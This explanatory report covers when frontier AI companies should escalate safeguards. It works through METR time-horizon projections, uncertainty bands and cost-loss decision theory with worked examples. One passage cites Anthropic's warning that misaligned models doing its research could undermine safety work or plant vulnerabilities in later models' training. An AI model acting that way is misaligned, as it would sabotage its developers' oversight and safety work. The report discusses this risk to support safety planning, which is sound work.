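# Escalating on the upper bound of AI capability projections

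## What does it mean to escalate on an upper bound?

Companies that develop advanced AI models try to estimate how soon those models could become dangerous, for instance by helping a novice build a biological weapon or by automating AI research. These estimates are uncertain, so a careful company projects a range of capability levels. Escalating on the upper bound means acting as soon as the top of that range reaches a danger level set in advance, rather than waiting for the middle to reach it. The two rules can trigger action many months apart, and the choice between them affects how often a company acts too late or unnecessarily.

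The estimates rest on dangerous-capability evaluations. Evaluators give a model tasks related to a particular harm, such as breaking into a simulated corporate network, and score the results. The company then compares the scores with a capability threshold, a predefined level of dangerous capability at which it must strengthen its safeguards or conduct a review. OpenAI, for example, has a threshold for models that give people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Nine of the twelve company policies compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, contain capability thresholds.

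Most thresholds are defined in words rather than numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that only one of Anthropic's thresholds, for a dramatic acceleration of AI development, had a quantitative definition, and noted that the company did not say how it would measure the acceleration. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that thresholds also differ so much between companies that outsiders struggle to compare them or to verify that a model has crossed one. A rule about upper bounds has to compare two numbers, the projection's upper bound and the threshold, and many policies don't supply both.

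Escalation is a step that passes a matter to more senior people or brings stronger safeguards into force. It can range from holding a meeting to halting work on a model. METR counted nine policies with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. The more drastic steps take time to prepare. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, gives this as a reason for setting thresholds early, since addressing severe biological or cyber risks may require considerable resources and lead time before a model's release. A company that tests only its current model may learn that a threshold has been crossed when it is too late to prepare, so it needs a projection of future capabilities.

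### What a projection contains

A projection is an estimate of what a capability measure will be at a stated future date. The time until that date is the look-ahead period, and a sensible company would make it at least as long as it needs to build its safeguards. The central estimate is the middle value of the projection, which is as likely to be too low as too high. The uncertainty band is the range around the central estimate in which the company expects the true value to fall with a stated probability.

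Percentiles mark the edges of the band. The outcome should fall below the 95th percentile 95 times in 100 and below the 5th percentile only 5 times in 100, so the band between them should contain the outcome nine times in ten. "Upper bound" here means the 95th percentile unless stated otherwise. Despite the name, the true value can exceed it, and in a well-made projection will do so about one time in twenty.

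The time horizon is a measure that suits this kind of projection. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software and research tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to each model's success rate against task length. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which its curve falls to 50%. Because the time horizon measures difficulty, a model with a time horizon of ten hours does not necessarily work for ten hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that AI agents work at several times human speed on the tasks they complete.

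Time horizons have grown exponentially, which makes them easy to project. Kwa and colleagues found that they doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks and estimated a doubling time of 130.8 days (4.3 months) since 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's figures in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the update showed a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months and models completing tasks that take a person about a working week.

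### Uncertainty about today's model and about the next one

In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra projected the longest time horizon that any model would have at the end of the year. The central estimate was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. Cotra (2026) revisited the projection in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. By then, METR had measured the time horizon of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

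The January range was for models that did not yet exist, while the March interval was for a model that METR had already tested. Their widths are not directly comparable, since one covers 60% of the probability and the other 95%. Uncertainty about today's model comes from the test used to measure it. When METR (2026) examined its own modelling choices, the largest source of uncertainty was which tasks happened to be in the test, which often changed the estimate by a factor of 2 in either direction. At that time, very few of the tasks were long enough to challenge the best models, and METR warned in May 2026 that values above 16 hours were unreliable. A company can reduce this uncertainty by building more and longer tasks.

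Better tests do much less to reduce uncertainty about a future model. The pace of progress may change, or a training run may turn out unexpectedly well, and much of that uncertainty will resolve only with time. Every projection has both kinds of uncertainty, because it starts from a measurement of the present and then adds growth. The starting measurement can be the less certain part. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis of METR's data by the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026), reports that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

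This distinction affects how a company should respond when an upper bound crosses a threshold. If a company had set a threshold at 40 hours, the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 would have extended past it even without projecting any growth. The alarm would have meant that the model might already be over the threshold, so the company would first need better measurement. If projected growth had set off the alarm, the company would need to prepare.

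### A worked example

The company in this example and all its numbers are invented, though the numbers resemble real figures from early 2026. The company measures capability by time horizon and has decided that a model with a 40-hour time horizon could automate enough AI research to need stronger safeguards.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Time horizon today | 10 hours |
| Doubling time | 4 months |
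| Capability threshold | 40 hours |
| Look-ahead period | 6 months |
| Uncertainty band, 5th to 95th percentile | a factor of 3 either way |

Six months is one and a half doublings, so the central estimate for that date is 10 × 2^1.5, or 28 hours. Dividing by 3 gives a lower bound of 9.4 hours, and multiplying by 3 gives an upper bound of 85 hours.

Under the upper-bound rule, the company escalates when the upper bound reaches the 40-hour threshold. The upper bound is already 85 hours, so the company escalates today. Under the central rule, it waits until the central estimate, now 28 hours, reaches the threshold. That will happen when the measured time horizon has grown from 10 to 14.1 hours, which takes two more months if the trend holds.

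The chance of a crossing within the six months depends on how the probability is spread inside the band. Quantities that grow by multiplication are often modeled with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. The 95th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so a factor of 3 implies a standard deviation of ln 3 / 1.645, or 0.67, on the logarithmic scale. The threshold lies ln(40/28.3), or 0.35, above the central estimate, which is 0.52 standard deviations. About 30% of a bell curve's area lies beyond that point, so the company faces about a 30% chance that its best model will have crossed the threshold by the end of the look-ahead period.

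An escalation today has a 70% chance of being a false alarm, meaning that no model crosses the threshold in the next six months. Many false alarms are early alarms, where a model crosses the threshold later. On the central path, the time horizon reaches 40 hours in month eight, two months after the look-ahead period ends, so an escalation today would count as an early alarm.

Waiting for the central rule carries the opposite risk, a late alarm, which is an escalation that comes after the crossing or too soon before it to leave time to prepare. When the central rule fires in month two, the central path puts the crossing exactly six months away, but by definition the crossing is as likely to come sooner as later. If the safeguards take the full six months to build, there is an even chance that the company has started too late.

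### How much earlier the upper-bound rule fires

The gap between the two rules follows a simple formula. Write H for the time horizon at the moment of checking, D for the doubling time, L for the look-ahead period, T for the threshold and k for the band factor, which is 3 in the example. The central rule fires once

H × 2^(L/D) ≥ T,

and the upper-bound rule fires once

k × H × 2^(L/D) ≥ T.

The second condition holds at a time horizon k times smaller than the first requires. Growth by a factor of k takes log2(k) doublings, and each doubling takes D months. If the band keeps the same relative width from one check to the next, then

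lead time = D × log2(k).

With a doubling time of 4 months and a band factor of 3, the lead is 4 × 1.585, or 6.3 months. The wait in the example is only two months because the upper bound had already reached 40 hours before today. A company that had been checking all along would have escalated 4.3 months ago, when the time horizon was 4.7 hours.

In the formula, the lead depends only on the speed of progress and the width of the band, not on the threshold or the look-ahead period. The table gives the lead in months for three doubling times.

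| Doubling time | Band factor 2 | Band factor 3 | Band factor 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 3.6 | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| 4 months | 4.0 | 6.3 | 9.3 |
| 7 months | 7.0 | 11.1 | 16.3 |

A band factor of 3 gave almost a year of warning at the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues measured. At the pace of late 2026, it gives less than six months. A company that keeps the same rule and measurement quality while progress speeds up therefore loses warning time without deciding to.

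The formula also converts a band in hours into a band in months. In the example, the central path crosses the threshold after 8 months, the upper edge after 1.7 and the lower edge after 14.3, so the band is 8 ± 6.3 months. Forecasters often publish their uncertainty as a range of dates. Kwa and colleagues, extending their trend, expected a time horizon of one working month between late 2028 and early 2031. A high bound on capability corresponds to an early bound on the date, so a company that follows an upper-bound rule should plan around the early end of such a range.

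The company could make a central rule fire on the same day as the upper-bound rule. It could lower the trigger from 40 hours to 13.3, leaving a safety buffer, which is a deliberate gap between the level that triggers action and the level that is dangerous. Or it could keep the trigger at 40 hours and lengthen the look-ahead from 6 months to 12.3. All three rules are equivalent while the band factor and the doubling time stay constant. If the uncertainty changes, the fixed buffer stays the same, but the upper-bound rule's margin grows when the measurements get worse and shrinks when they improve. Real bands also tend to widen as the look-ahead period lengthens, which increases the upper-bound rule's lead over the central rule.

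### The same rule as a probability

Any rule about a percentile is also a rule about the chance of crossing the threshold. By definition, 5% of the probability lies above the 95th percentile, so when that percentile is at or above the threshold, the chance of ending above the threshold is at least 5%. The upper-bound rule therefore means "escalate when the chance of crossing within the look-ahead period reaches 5%", and the central rule means "escalate when it reaches 50%". A rule on the 80th percentile would set the trigger at 20%. These equivalences don't depend on the lognormal shape, which was used only to calculate the 30%.

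Cotra's projection, for example, put the 80th percentile at about 40 hours, which means a 20% chance that some model would reach 40 hours by the end of 2026. A developer that set its threshold at 40 hours and expected to have the leading model would have escalated in January 2026 if its trigger was a 20% chance of reaching the threshold, but waited if its trigger was 50%.

In the worked example, the chance of crossing within the next six months was 5% when the upper-bound rule first fired, 4.3 months ago. It had risen to 15% two months ago, is 30% today, and will reach 50% in two months, when the central rule fires. A company that follows the central rule has decided that a 45% chance of crossing a danger threshold is not yet a reason to act, so the rule seems less neutral than its name suggests. The upper-bound rule is also a choice, because its 5% trigger is only a convention. The right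 trigger depends on how bad it would be to act too early or too late.

The first dispute is over how much harm it does to prepare for a crossing that does not come. A low trigger is easy to defend if missing a crossing would do far more damage, but harder if escalation delays products and diverts safety staff. The second dispute is over how people respond to repeated false alarms. When an upper-bound rule first fires, the projection implies a 19 in 20 chance that no crossing will follow within the look-ahead period, and repeated false alarms may cause alarm fatigue, making responses weaker or slower. The third dispute is over whether companies will use a wide interval as an excuse not to act. With an interval from 5 to 66 hours, a company using the central rule can argue that the evidence is too vague to act on, and a company using the upper-bound rule can dismiss its own alarm as a product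 of bad measurement.

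## When does acting early cost less than waiting?

Road authorities face a small version of the escalation problem when they decide whether to grit the roads on a winter evening. Gritting wastes salt and wages if no ice forms, but drivers crash if ice forms on untreated roads. Meteorologists use the cost-loss model to work out how likely ice has to be before gritting is worthwhile, and an AI company can use it to choose the probability at which it escalates.

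### The cost-loss model

Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces the model to the early twentieth century. In the model, a decision-maker can pay a cost C for protection before knowing whether a harmful event will happen. Without protection, the event causes a loss L.

| | Event happens | No event |
|---|---|---|
| Act | C | C |
| Wait | L | 0 |

Let p be the probability of the event. Acting costs C whatever happens. Waiting costs L with probability p and nothing otherwise, which averages pL. Acting is cheaper on average when C < pL, or

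p > C/L.

*Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) gives the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, which is worth taking once the probability of that loss passes 10%. The paper builds on the work of Allan Murphy, a meteorologist who devised ways to measure a forecast's value to its users.

For an AI developer, the event is a model crossing a capability threshold before its safeguards are ready. C is the cost of escalating, and L is the harm from that crossing. The upper-bound rule, which escalates at a 5% chance of a crossing, is right if L is 20 times C, while the central rule, which waits for a 50% chance, is right only if L is twice C. In the worked example, the chance is 30%, so escalating today is worthwhile if L is more than 3.3 times C.

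A loss of only twice the cost of protection would be unusual in the fields where researchers have estimated the ratio. Richardson lists cost-to-loss ratios (C/L) of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft and 0.125 for gritting roads, which means the loss is between 8 and 100 times the cost. A few studies of weather can't settle the ratio for AI, but a company that assumes the loss is only twice the cost should be able to explain why its case is so different.

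Richardson also measured how much users gain from a single best-guess forecast of rain five days ahead. Users whose C/L was below 0.2 did no better with it than they would have by always or never protecting themselves. Forecasts that gave probabilities helped a much wider range of users, because each could choose a suitable probability at which to act. A company that looks only at its central estimate is in effect using a best-guess forecast, which is least useful when the possible loss is large compared with the cost of protection.

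The rule p > C/L holds only if the probabilities are reliable, meaning that events given a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time. If crossings that a company gives a 5% chance happen 15% of the time, its 5% trigger is really a 15% trigger.

### Partial protection and reusable safeguards

Safeguards rarely remove a danger completely. Richardson's general version of the model gives each of the four combinations in the table its own cost. Suppose protection averts a fraction r of the loss. Acting then costs C if there is no crossing and C + (1 − r)L if there is one, so the average cost of acting is C + p(1 − r)L. That is less than pL when

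p > C/(rL).

The company therefore compares the cost of a safeguard with the loss it can prevent. If a safeguard prevents only half the loss, the loss must be twice as likely to justify the same cost.

| Trigger percentile | Chance of crossing | L if protection is complete | L if protection averts half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 5% | 20 C | 40 C |
| 90th | 10% | 10 C | 20 C |
| 80th | 20% | 5 C | 10 C |
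| 50th | 50% | 2 C | 4 C |

Incomplete protection favors waiting. Early alarms favor acting, because a company that builds safeguards too soon can often use them when the crossing does come. In the worked example, where the central path crosses the threshold in month eight, much of the money would be spent early rather than wasted. If the company keeps a fraction s of the value of its spending when no crossing comes in time, and protection is complete, the trigger becomes

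p > (1 − s)C/(L − sC).

If the loss from acting too late (L) is 10 times the cost of acting early (C), acting early is worthwhile once the probability that it will be needed exceeds 10%. That threshold drops to 5.3% if the early work keeps half its value even when it turns out not to be needed. The lower threshold applies to lasting work such as securing a data center, but not to a month of lost sales, which has no later value.

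### What each mistake costs

If the alarm comes late, a dangerous model can be running before its defenses exist. A thief may copy its weights, the numerical parameters needed to run it, and no later safeguard can recover them. Customers may also misuse it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors people could use its models for malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure, and that misuse in biology could do even more harm. The company also warned of misaligned models, which behave in ways their developers did not intend. Because Anthropic's models do a growing share of its research, such behavior could undermine safety work or plant vulnerabilities in the training of later models. The threshold in the worked example concerns this kind of automated research.

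Anthropic added that the harm from a catastrophic incident might exceed the capacity of the whole insurance industry. This suggests that L could be very large, though it doesn't give a figure.

A false alarm delays releases and takes up staff time. Engineers who harden a system against a danger that is still a year away are not working on today's problems. A delay also keeps the model from people who would use it for protection, such as security teams looking for flaws in their own software. Those flaws stay unfixed in the meantime, which puts the public at risk.

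The cost of delay is the easiest of these to estimate. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), or about $185 million a day. If a false alarm stopped all sales for 30 days, the company would lose about $5.5 billion in revenue. With a 30% chance of a crossing, the pause would be worth that cost if it averted a loss of more than $18 billion. With a 5% chance, the loss averted would have to exceed $111 billion.

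The real cost of delaying one model should be much lower, because the older ones keep selling. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic disabled its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the US government barred foreigners from using them, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The order did not affect the company's other models, according to Ranasinghe (2026) in *Anthropic Halts Foreign Accesss To Fable 5 And Mythos 5*. Customers who want the new model may also buy it later, so some revenue is only delayed.

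Revenue also overstates the loss because serving customers costs money. Nolan gives Anthropic's adjusted operating margin as 15%, which leaves about $28 million a day. The loss would be that small only if expenses fell in proportion to sales, but a company that has committed to pay for computing power can't easily cut that expense. The direct cost of a full stop is therefore between $28 million and $185 million a day. A long delay could cost more if customers moved permanently to a competitor.

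The company bears most of C, while people outside it would bear most of L. A company that counted only its own losses would therefore set its trigger too high, even with perfect forecasts. This is one reason to involve someone outside the company in choosing the ratio. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to decide how much risk is acceptable.

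### Safeguards take time to build

A safeguard for an AI model may take months to build, and a company that starts late is exposed until it finishes.

Suppose that each month in which a model is over the threshold without safeguards does an amount of harm m, and that each month of postponement saves the company an amount c. If the company starts a month later, it also finishes a month later. That adds up to a month of exposure if the crossing comes before the finish, and none if it comes afterwards. The average cost of another month's wait is therefore roughly m times the chance of a crossing before the safeguards are ready. The company should start when

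P(crossing within the build time) > c/m.

This is the cost-loss rule with monthly rates in place of C and L. The build time includes approvals and the gap between checks, so the look-ahead period has to cover those too. In the worked example, if the safeguards take six months to build, the company should start today when the harm from a month of exposure is more than 3.3 times the savings from a month of postponement.

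When the look-ahead period equals the build time, the probability at which a company starts work is also its chance of finishing after the crossing. A company that starts at 5% therefore has a 1 in 20 chance of being late, or a higher one if it has underestimated the work. Suppose the company in the example looks six months ahead but its safeguards take nine. With the same band factor, it would have a 19% chance of finishing late if it started when the upper-bound rule first fired, and a 78% chance if it waited for the central rule.

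A company can limit the damage by holding a model back until its safeguards are ready. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and restored it 19 days later, on July 1, after adding guardrails against a cybersecurity risk, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. If outsiders can do harm only once they have access, and the company is sure to hold the model back, a late alarm just delays the release. L is then not much larger than C, and the central rule is easier to defend.

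Holding back a release does not protect the weights from theft or stop the company's own staff from using the model for research. Thresholds for those dangers need to trigger earlier than thresholds for misuse by customers.

### Waiting for better information

Waiting can also be reasonable, because the next measurement may show that the precaution is unnecessary. Economists use the term "real option" for the opportunity to delay a decision until more is known. This opportunity is valuable when the action is hard to undo and waiting does little harm.

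In the worked example, suppose L is 5 times C and a new test in a month will move the chance of a crossing from 30% to either 60% or 10%. For the average to stay at 30%, the higher result must have a 40% chance and the lower one a 60% chance. Acting today costs C. If the company waits, it acts after the higher result, at a cost of C. After the lower result it does nothing, and its average loss is 10% of 5C, or 0.5C. The average cost of waiting is 0.4 × C + 0.6 × 0.5C, or 0.7C.

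Waiting a month saves 0.3C in this case if the delay does no harm. The saving is gone if the delay raises the chance of the loss by more than 6 percentage points.

If L is 20 times C, the same test has no value for this decision, because even a 10% chance would mean an average loss of 2C. The company would act after either result, so it might as well act today. A company that says it needs more data should therefore be able to name a result that would change its decision.

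A company can often start work without committing to the full cost. Suppose L is again 5 times C, the first month of work costs a tenth of C, and the company can stop after that month. It starts now, runs the test, and pays the other nine tenths only if the test gives the higher result. The average cost is 0.1C + 0.4 × 0.9C + 0.6 × 0.5C, or 0.76C. That is 0.06C more than waiting, and the safeguards stay on schedule. Starting now is worth the extra cost if a late start would add more than 1.2 percentage points to the chance of the loss. The threshold for committing the full amount today is 6 points.

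A company should therefore take low-cost, reversible steps at a lower probability than costly ones. Suppose extra testing costs 0.2% of L and, by improving later decisions, averts 5% of L if a crossing comes. The company should then test once the probability of a crossing reaches 0.2/5, or 4%. If holding back a release costs 20% of L and averts 80% of it, the trigger is 25%. On the example's figures, the company should have ordered the tests nearly five months ago and held back the release about 18 days ago. Even a low-cost step is unjustified if it averts no loss, as with a meeting that leads to no decision.

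Waiting can be irreversible too, so the usual economic advice to delay an irreversible investment is not always right here. Anthropic switched Fable 5 off and on again within three weeks, but a company whose weights have been stolen has no comparable way to undo the theft.

### If nobody knows the size of the loss

Nobody has reliable figures for L. Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions. They recommend that companies use limits on acceptable risk to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds to make decisions. They also warn that such limits may tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates of risk. The cost-loss model is open to the same abuse, since a company that wants to wait can lower its estimate of L.

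A company that skips the calculation still assumes a ratio of loss to cost, because whichever percentile it acts on implies one. Picking the median, for example, assumes that an unprotected crossing is only twice as bad as an escalation. The company doesn't need an exact ratio. If the chance of a crossing is 30% and escalating gives complete protection, it only has to judge whether the loss is more than 3.3 times the cost. People whose estimates of the harm from a stolen model differ by a factor of a hundred may still agree on that.

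L can also include losses other than money. Palmer and Richardson include human suffering, though they note that it needs a numerical value. Richardson describes how to find one by asking people to choose between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble. A board could ask its members whether they would accept a guaranteed one-month delay to remove a 5% chance of an unprotected crossing, then repeat the question with other percentages. Each member's trigger is the percentage at which they find the choice hard. People who dislike large risks will give a figure lower than C/L, and Richardson thinks most people dislike such risks.

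If the loss L is human extinction, C/L is almost zero, and nearly any probability seems to justify nearly any precaution. But a larger L has a limited effect on timing, at least in the worked example. With L at 20 times C, the trigger fired 4.3 months ago. It would have fired 9.9 months ago at 1,000 times C and 16.3 months ago at a million times. Multiplying the loss by a thousand moves the trigger by only about half a year because the chance of a crossing grows quickly as the central estimate approaches the threshold.

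Those dates depend on the far tail of the lognormal curve, which nobody can check against experience. A one-in-a-million chance calculated from a few years of data depends mostly on the choice of curve, and a curve with a fatter tail would have produced a much earlier warning.

The size of the loss also matters only to the extent that a precaution can reduce it. If competitors are about to release similar models, one company's delay may avert very little of the loss. If L is 1,000 times C and the delay averts 1% of L, the trigger is 10%, no lower than for an ordinary risk. When several precautions pass the test, the company can choose between them by comparing prL − C, the average harm each one averts minus its cost.

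### Can precaution rule itself out?

The law professor Cass Sunstein argues that reasoning from worst cases can't guide decisions at all. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) criticizes the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act against a possible harm before anyone has proved it. In its strong form, he argues, the principle forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between, because each option creates some risk. He suggests that people overlook this because they concentrate on one danger at a time and tend to neglect how likely it is.

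The objection applies to an AI company that wants to avoid every action with a catastrophic worst case. Releasing a model that is good at finding software flaws could help someone attack a power grid. Withholding it could leave the grid's operators unaware of a flaw that an attacker finds by other means, so the company would have to reject both options.

Escalating at the 95th percentile rests on a stated probability and an implied ratio of costs, so it is not a strong precautionary principle in this sense. Sunstein accepts that even a low risk can justify regulation and that it makes sense to spend money to prevent a small chance of disaster. His objection does apply to a company that uses the upper bound for the danger but a central estimate for the harm done by its precautions. A consistent company would estimate both in the same way and include the lost defensive uses in C. Repeated false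 alarms can also add to the cost if people stop responding. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes*, which adds declining trust to the cost-loss model, found that the value of a forecast is highly sensitive to such assumptions.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel defends precaution without relying on expected costs alone. He answers the charge that precaution is incoherent with a principle of proportionality, which he divides into consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the reasoning behind a precaution must not also count against it. Efficiency means choosing the less costly of the precautions that pass this test. Steel also holds that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction against serious threats, so a company could not postpone the comparison forever while it waited for better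 numbers.

Steel rejects some easier replies. One is to ignore any danger whose evidence falls below a fixed minimum. That fails when the evidence that the precaution would itself cause harm also meets the minimum, since the principle then supports both taking the precaution and avoiding it. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would instead limit worst-case reasoning to situations where nobody knows the probabilities, the precaution is sure to work and requires giving up very little, and every alternative may end in catastrophe. Steel replies that almost any rule would favor precaution in such an easy case, so Gardiner's proposal gives little help with harder ones.

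Climate policy illustrates consistency, the requirement that a rule used to justify a precaution must not also rule it out. Steel argues that climate change could seriously harm many millions of people, while an effective carbon tax would reduce world output by an estimated 1% to 3.5% by 2050. A rule to prevent catastrophes supports the tax and gives no reason to reject it, because losing that much output is not a catastrophe. Building safeguards early for an AI model also meets the requirement, since it mainly takes money and time. Withholding a model that defenders need may not meet it, if doing so could also plausibly lead to a catastrophe. Efficiency then favors measures with fewer drawbacks, such as giving the model to selected defenders first.

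Much depends on what counts as a catastrophe. In a review of Steel's book, Manson objects that Steel never defines the term. Manson also argues that Steel counts the same harm two or three times, because Steel asks for caution when assessing the scientific evidence, when choosing a decision rule and again when making the decision.

The AI company in the example would make this mistake if it lowered its trigger from 40 hours to 13.3 as a safety buffer and then escalated when the upper bound reached 13.3. Either measure alone amounts to acting on a 5% chance of reaching 40 hours. Together they make the company act on a chance of about 1 in 2,000, more than a year before the central rule would have it escalate. A board that meant to treat an unprotected crossing as 20 times worse than an escalation would in practice treat it as 2,000 times worse.

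## How is the upper bound calculated, and has it held?

The worked example used an invented band of a factor of 3 in either direction. METR publishes real bands with its time horizons, and in November 2025 it projected one of these bands forward to argue that OpenAI's next six months of development would pose little risk.

### From test results to a time horizon

The test suite that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. A model usually attempts each task six to eight times, and METR counts every attempt as a success or a failure. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve in which the chance of success p falls as tasks get longer:

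p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, and h and β are numbers that METR fits separately for each model. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as t increases. METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed results most likely, and it gives tasks from large families less weight so that twenty similar puzzles don't count as twenty independent tests.

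For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, METR estimated a 50% success rate on tasks of 2 hours 42 minutes and 80% on tasks of about half an hour. Those two points imply a β of 0.82. On the same curve, the model has a 29% chance of completing an eight-hour task and a 16% chance of completing a twenty-hour one, so it should sometimes complete tasks far longer than its time horizon.

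A different set of tasks would have given a different curve. METR estimates how much the curve would vary with a bootstrap, which simulates other test suites by resampling the real one. Each round draws task families at random, with repeats allowed, then tasks from those families, then attempts at those tasks, and fits the curve again. Kwa and colleagues ran 10,000 rounds. The middle 95% of the results form the published interval, so its upper end is the 97.5th percentile, a slightly more cautious choice than the 95th percentile in the worked example.

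### From time horizons to a projection

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's time horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth. Its slope implied a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% interval from 171 to 249. They were more confident in this slope than in any single model's time horizon, because a suite with unusually easy tasks would raise every model's estimate but leave the slope almost unchanged.

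The projection then follows the same method as the worked example. With a doubling time of 212 days, the latest time horizon grows by a factor of 1.8 in six months. The two ends of the interval give factors of 1.7 and 2.1, so using the fast end raises the six-month figure by only about 15%. Uncertainty in the starting point matters much more, since METR puts the usual error in a single time horizon at about a factor of 2 in each direction. Over two years the slope also becomes important, because the fast end gives 77% more growth than the central value.

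To test the trend more widely, Kwa and colleagues also resampled the models as well as the tasks, varied the settings of the fit, and multiplied the human completion times by random errors. Most of the uncertainty still came from the limited set of tasks and attempts. For a company with a six-month look-ahead period, adding more and longer test tasks would therefore narrow the band more than adding years of data.

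### What the band leaves out

The bootstrap doesn't account for uncertainty about which trend to use. When METR expanded its suite in January 2026, it published doubling times for several periods, and these differed by far more than the width of any one estimate's interval. The last column below applies each trend to a model with a 10-hour time horizon today, as in the worked example.

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth in six months | Time horizon after six months |
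|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, first suite | 212 days | 1.8 times | 18 hours |
| Since 2023, expanded suite | 131 days | 2.6 times | 26 hours |
| Since 2024, expanded suite | 89 days | 4.2 times | 42 hours |

If the threshold were 40 hours, the third trend would trigger even the central rule today. The shorter periods contain few models, so a company can't choose between these trends by how well each fits the data. It has to judge whether the recent pace will last.

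If models reached about 40 hours in November 2026 and the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, they will reach one working month, or 167 hours, around July 2027. Kwa and colleagues made the first long-range forecast, and its 80% interval starts in late 2028, more than a year later than that. They also ran the forecast on the 2024–2025 trend alone, which put half the probability in 2027 and early 2028, but they trusted that version less because it used data from six models.

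Doublings in human time may also differ in how much harder they make a task for AI models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) allowed for this when they reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and rose steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that time horizons grew exponentially, but part of that growth was in the range where difficulty hardly rose, which is a reason for some doubt about extrapolating the trend.

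Another weakness is that the published intervals treat human completion times as exact. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks lack valid measured times and rely on an expert's estimate instead. Among tasks of eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for only 5 of 31. It found that about 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of 4 of the true length. ErnestScribbler calculated that including this uncertainty widens the intervals by 14%, and that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the time horizons by 28% to 47%.

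The measured frontier is lower than the real one for several other reasons. Kwa and colleagues put limited effort into elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model, for example with better tools and instructions. They described their results as a reasonable lower bound. They also dated each model by its public announcement, although the developer may have been using it internally for months. METR warns that its published list is not a complete record of the most capable models. When it last updated that page, in May 2026, it had no time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

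Some omissions work in the other direction. Most of METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks. METR has also measured time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. Kwa and colleagues thought most of their uncertainty about the future came from the difference between test tasks and real work and from possible changes in the growth rate, but their plotted band doesn't include either source.

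### Why the upper side widens first

The published intervals have become lopsided as models have improved. The last two columns of the table show how many times smaller the lower end of the 95% interval is than the central estimate, and how many times larger the upper end is.

| Model | Central estimate | 95% interval | Below | Above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, first suite | 2 h 18 min | 1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min | 2.0 | 2.0 |
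| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, first suite | 2 h 42 min | 1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, first suite | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, expanded suite | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, expanded suite | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, expanded suite | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h | 1.9 | 3.4 |

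To show that a time horizon is no longer than 20 hours, METR needs tasks of around that length that the model mostly fails. The many short tasks constrain the curve well at short durations. If a model fails only a handful of long tasks, some bootstrap samples will leave most of them out, and the fitted curve then reaches 50% at a very long duration. The expanded suite still has no task longer than 30 hours. Cotra counted 19 software tasks in it that would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once.

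The two rows for Claude Opus 4.5 show how much of the interval's width comes from the test. When METR increased the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, the upper end of the interval fell from about 20 hours to 12, while the central estimate rose. METR had already doubted that the model could manage 20-hour tasks. Under the upper-bound rule, a company with a 15-hour threshold would have escalated with the first suite but not with the second.

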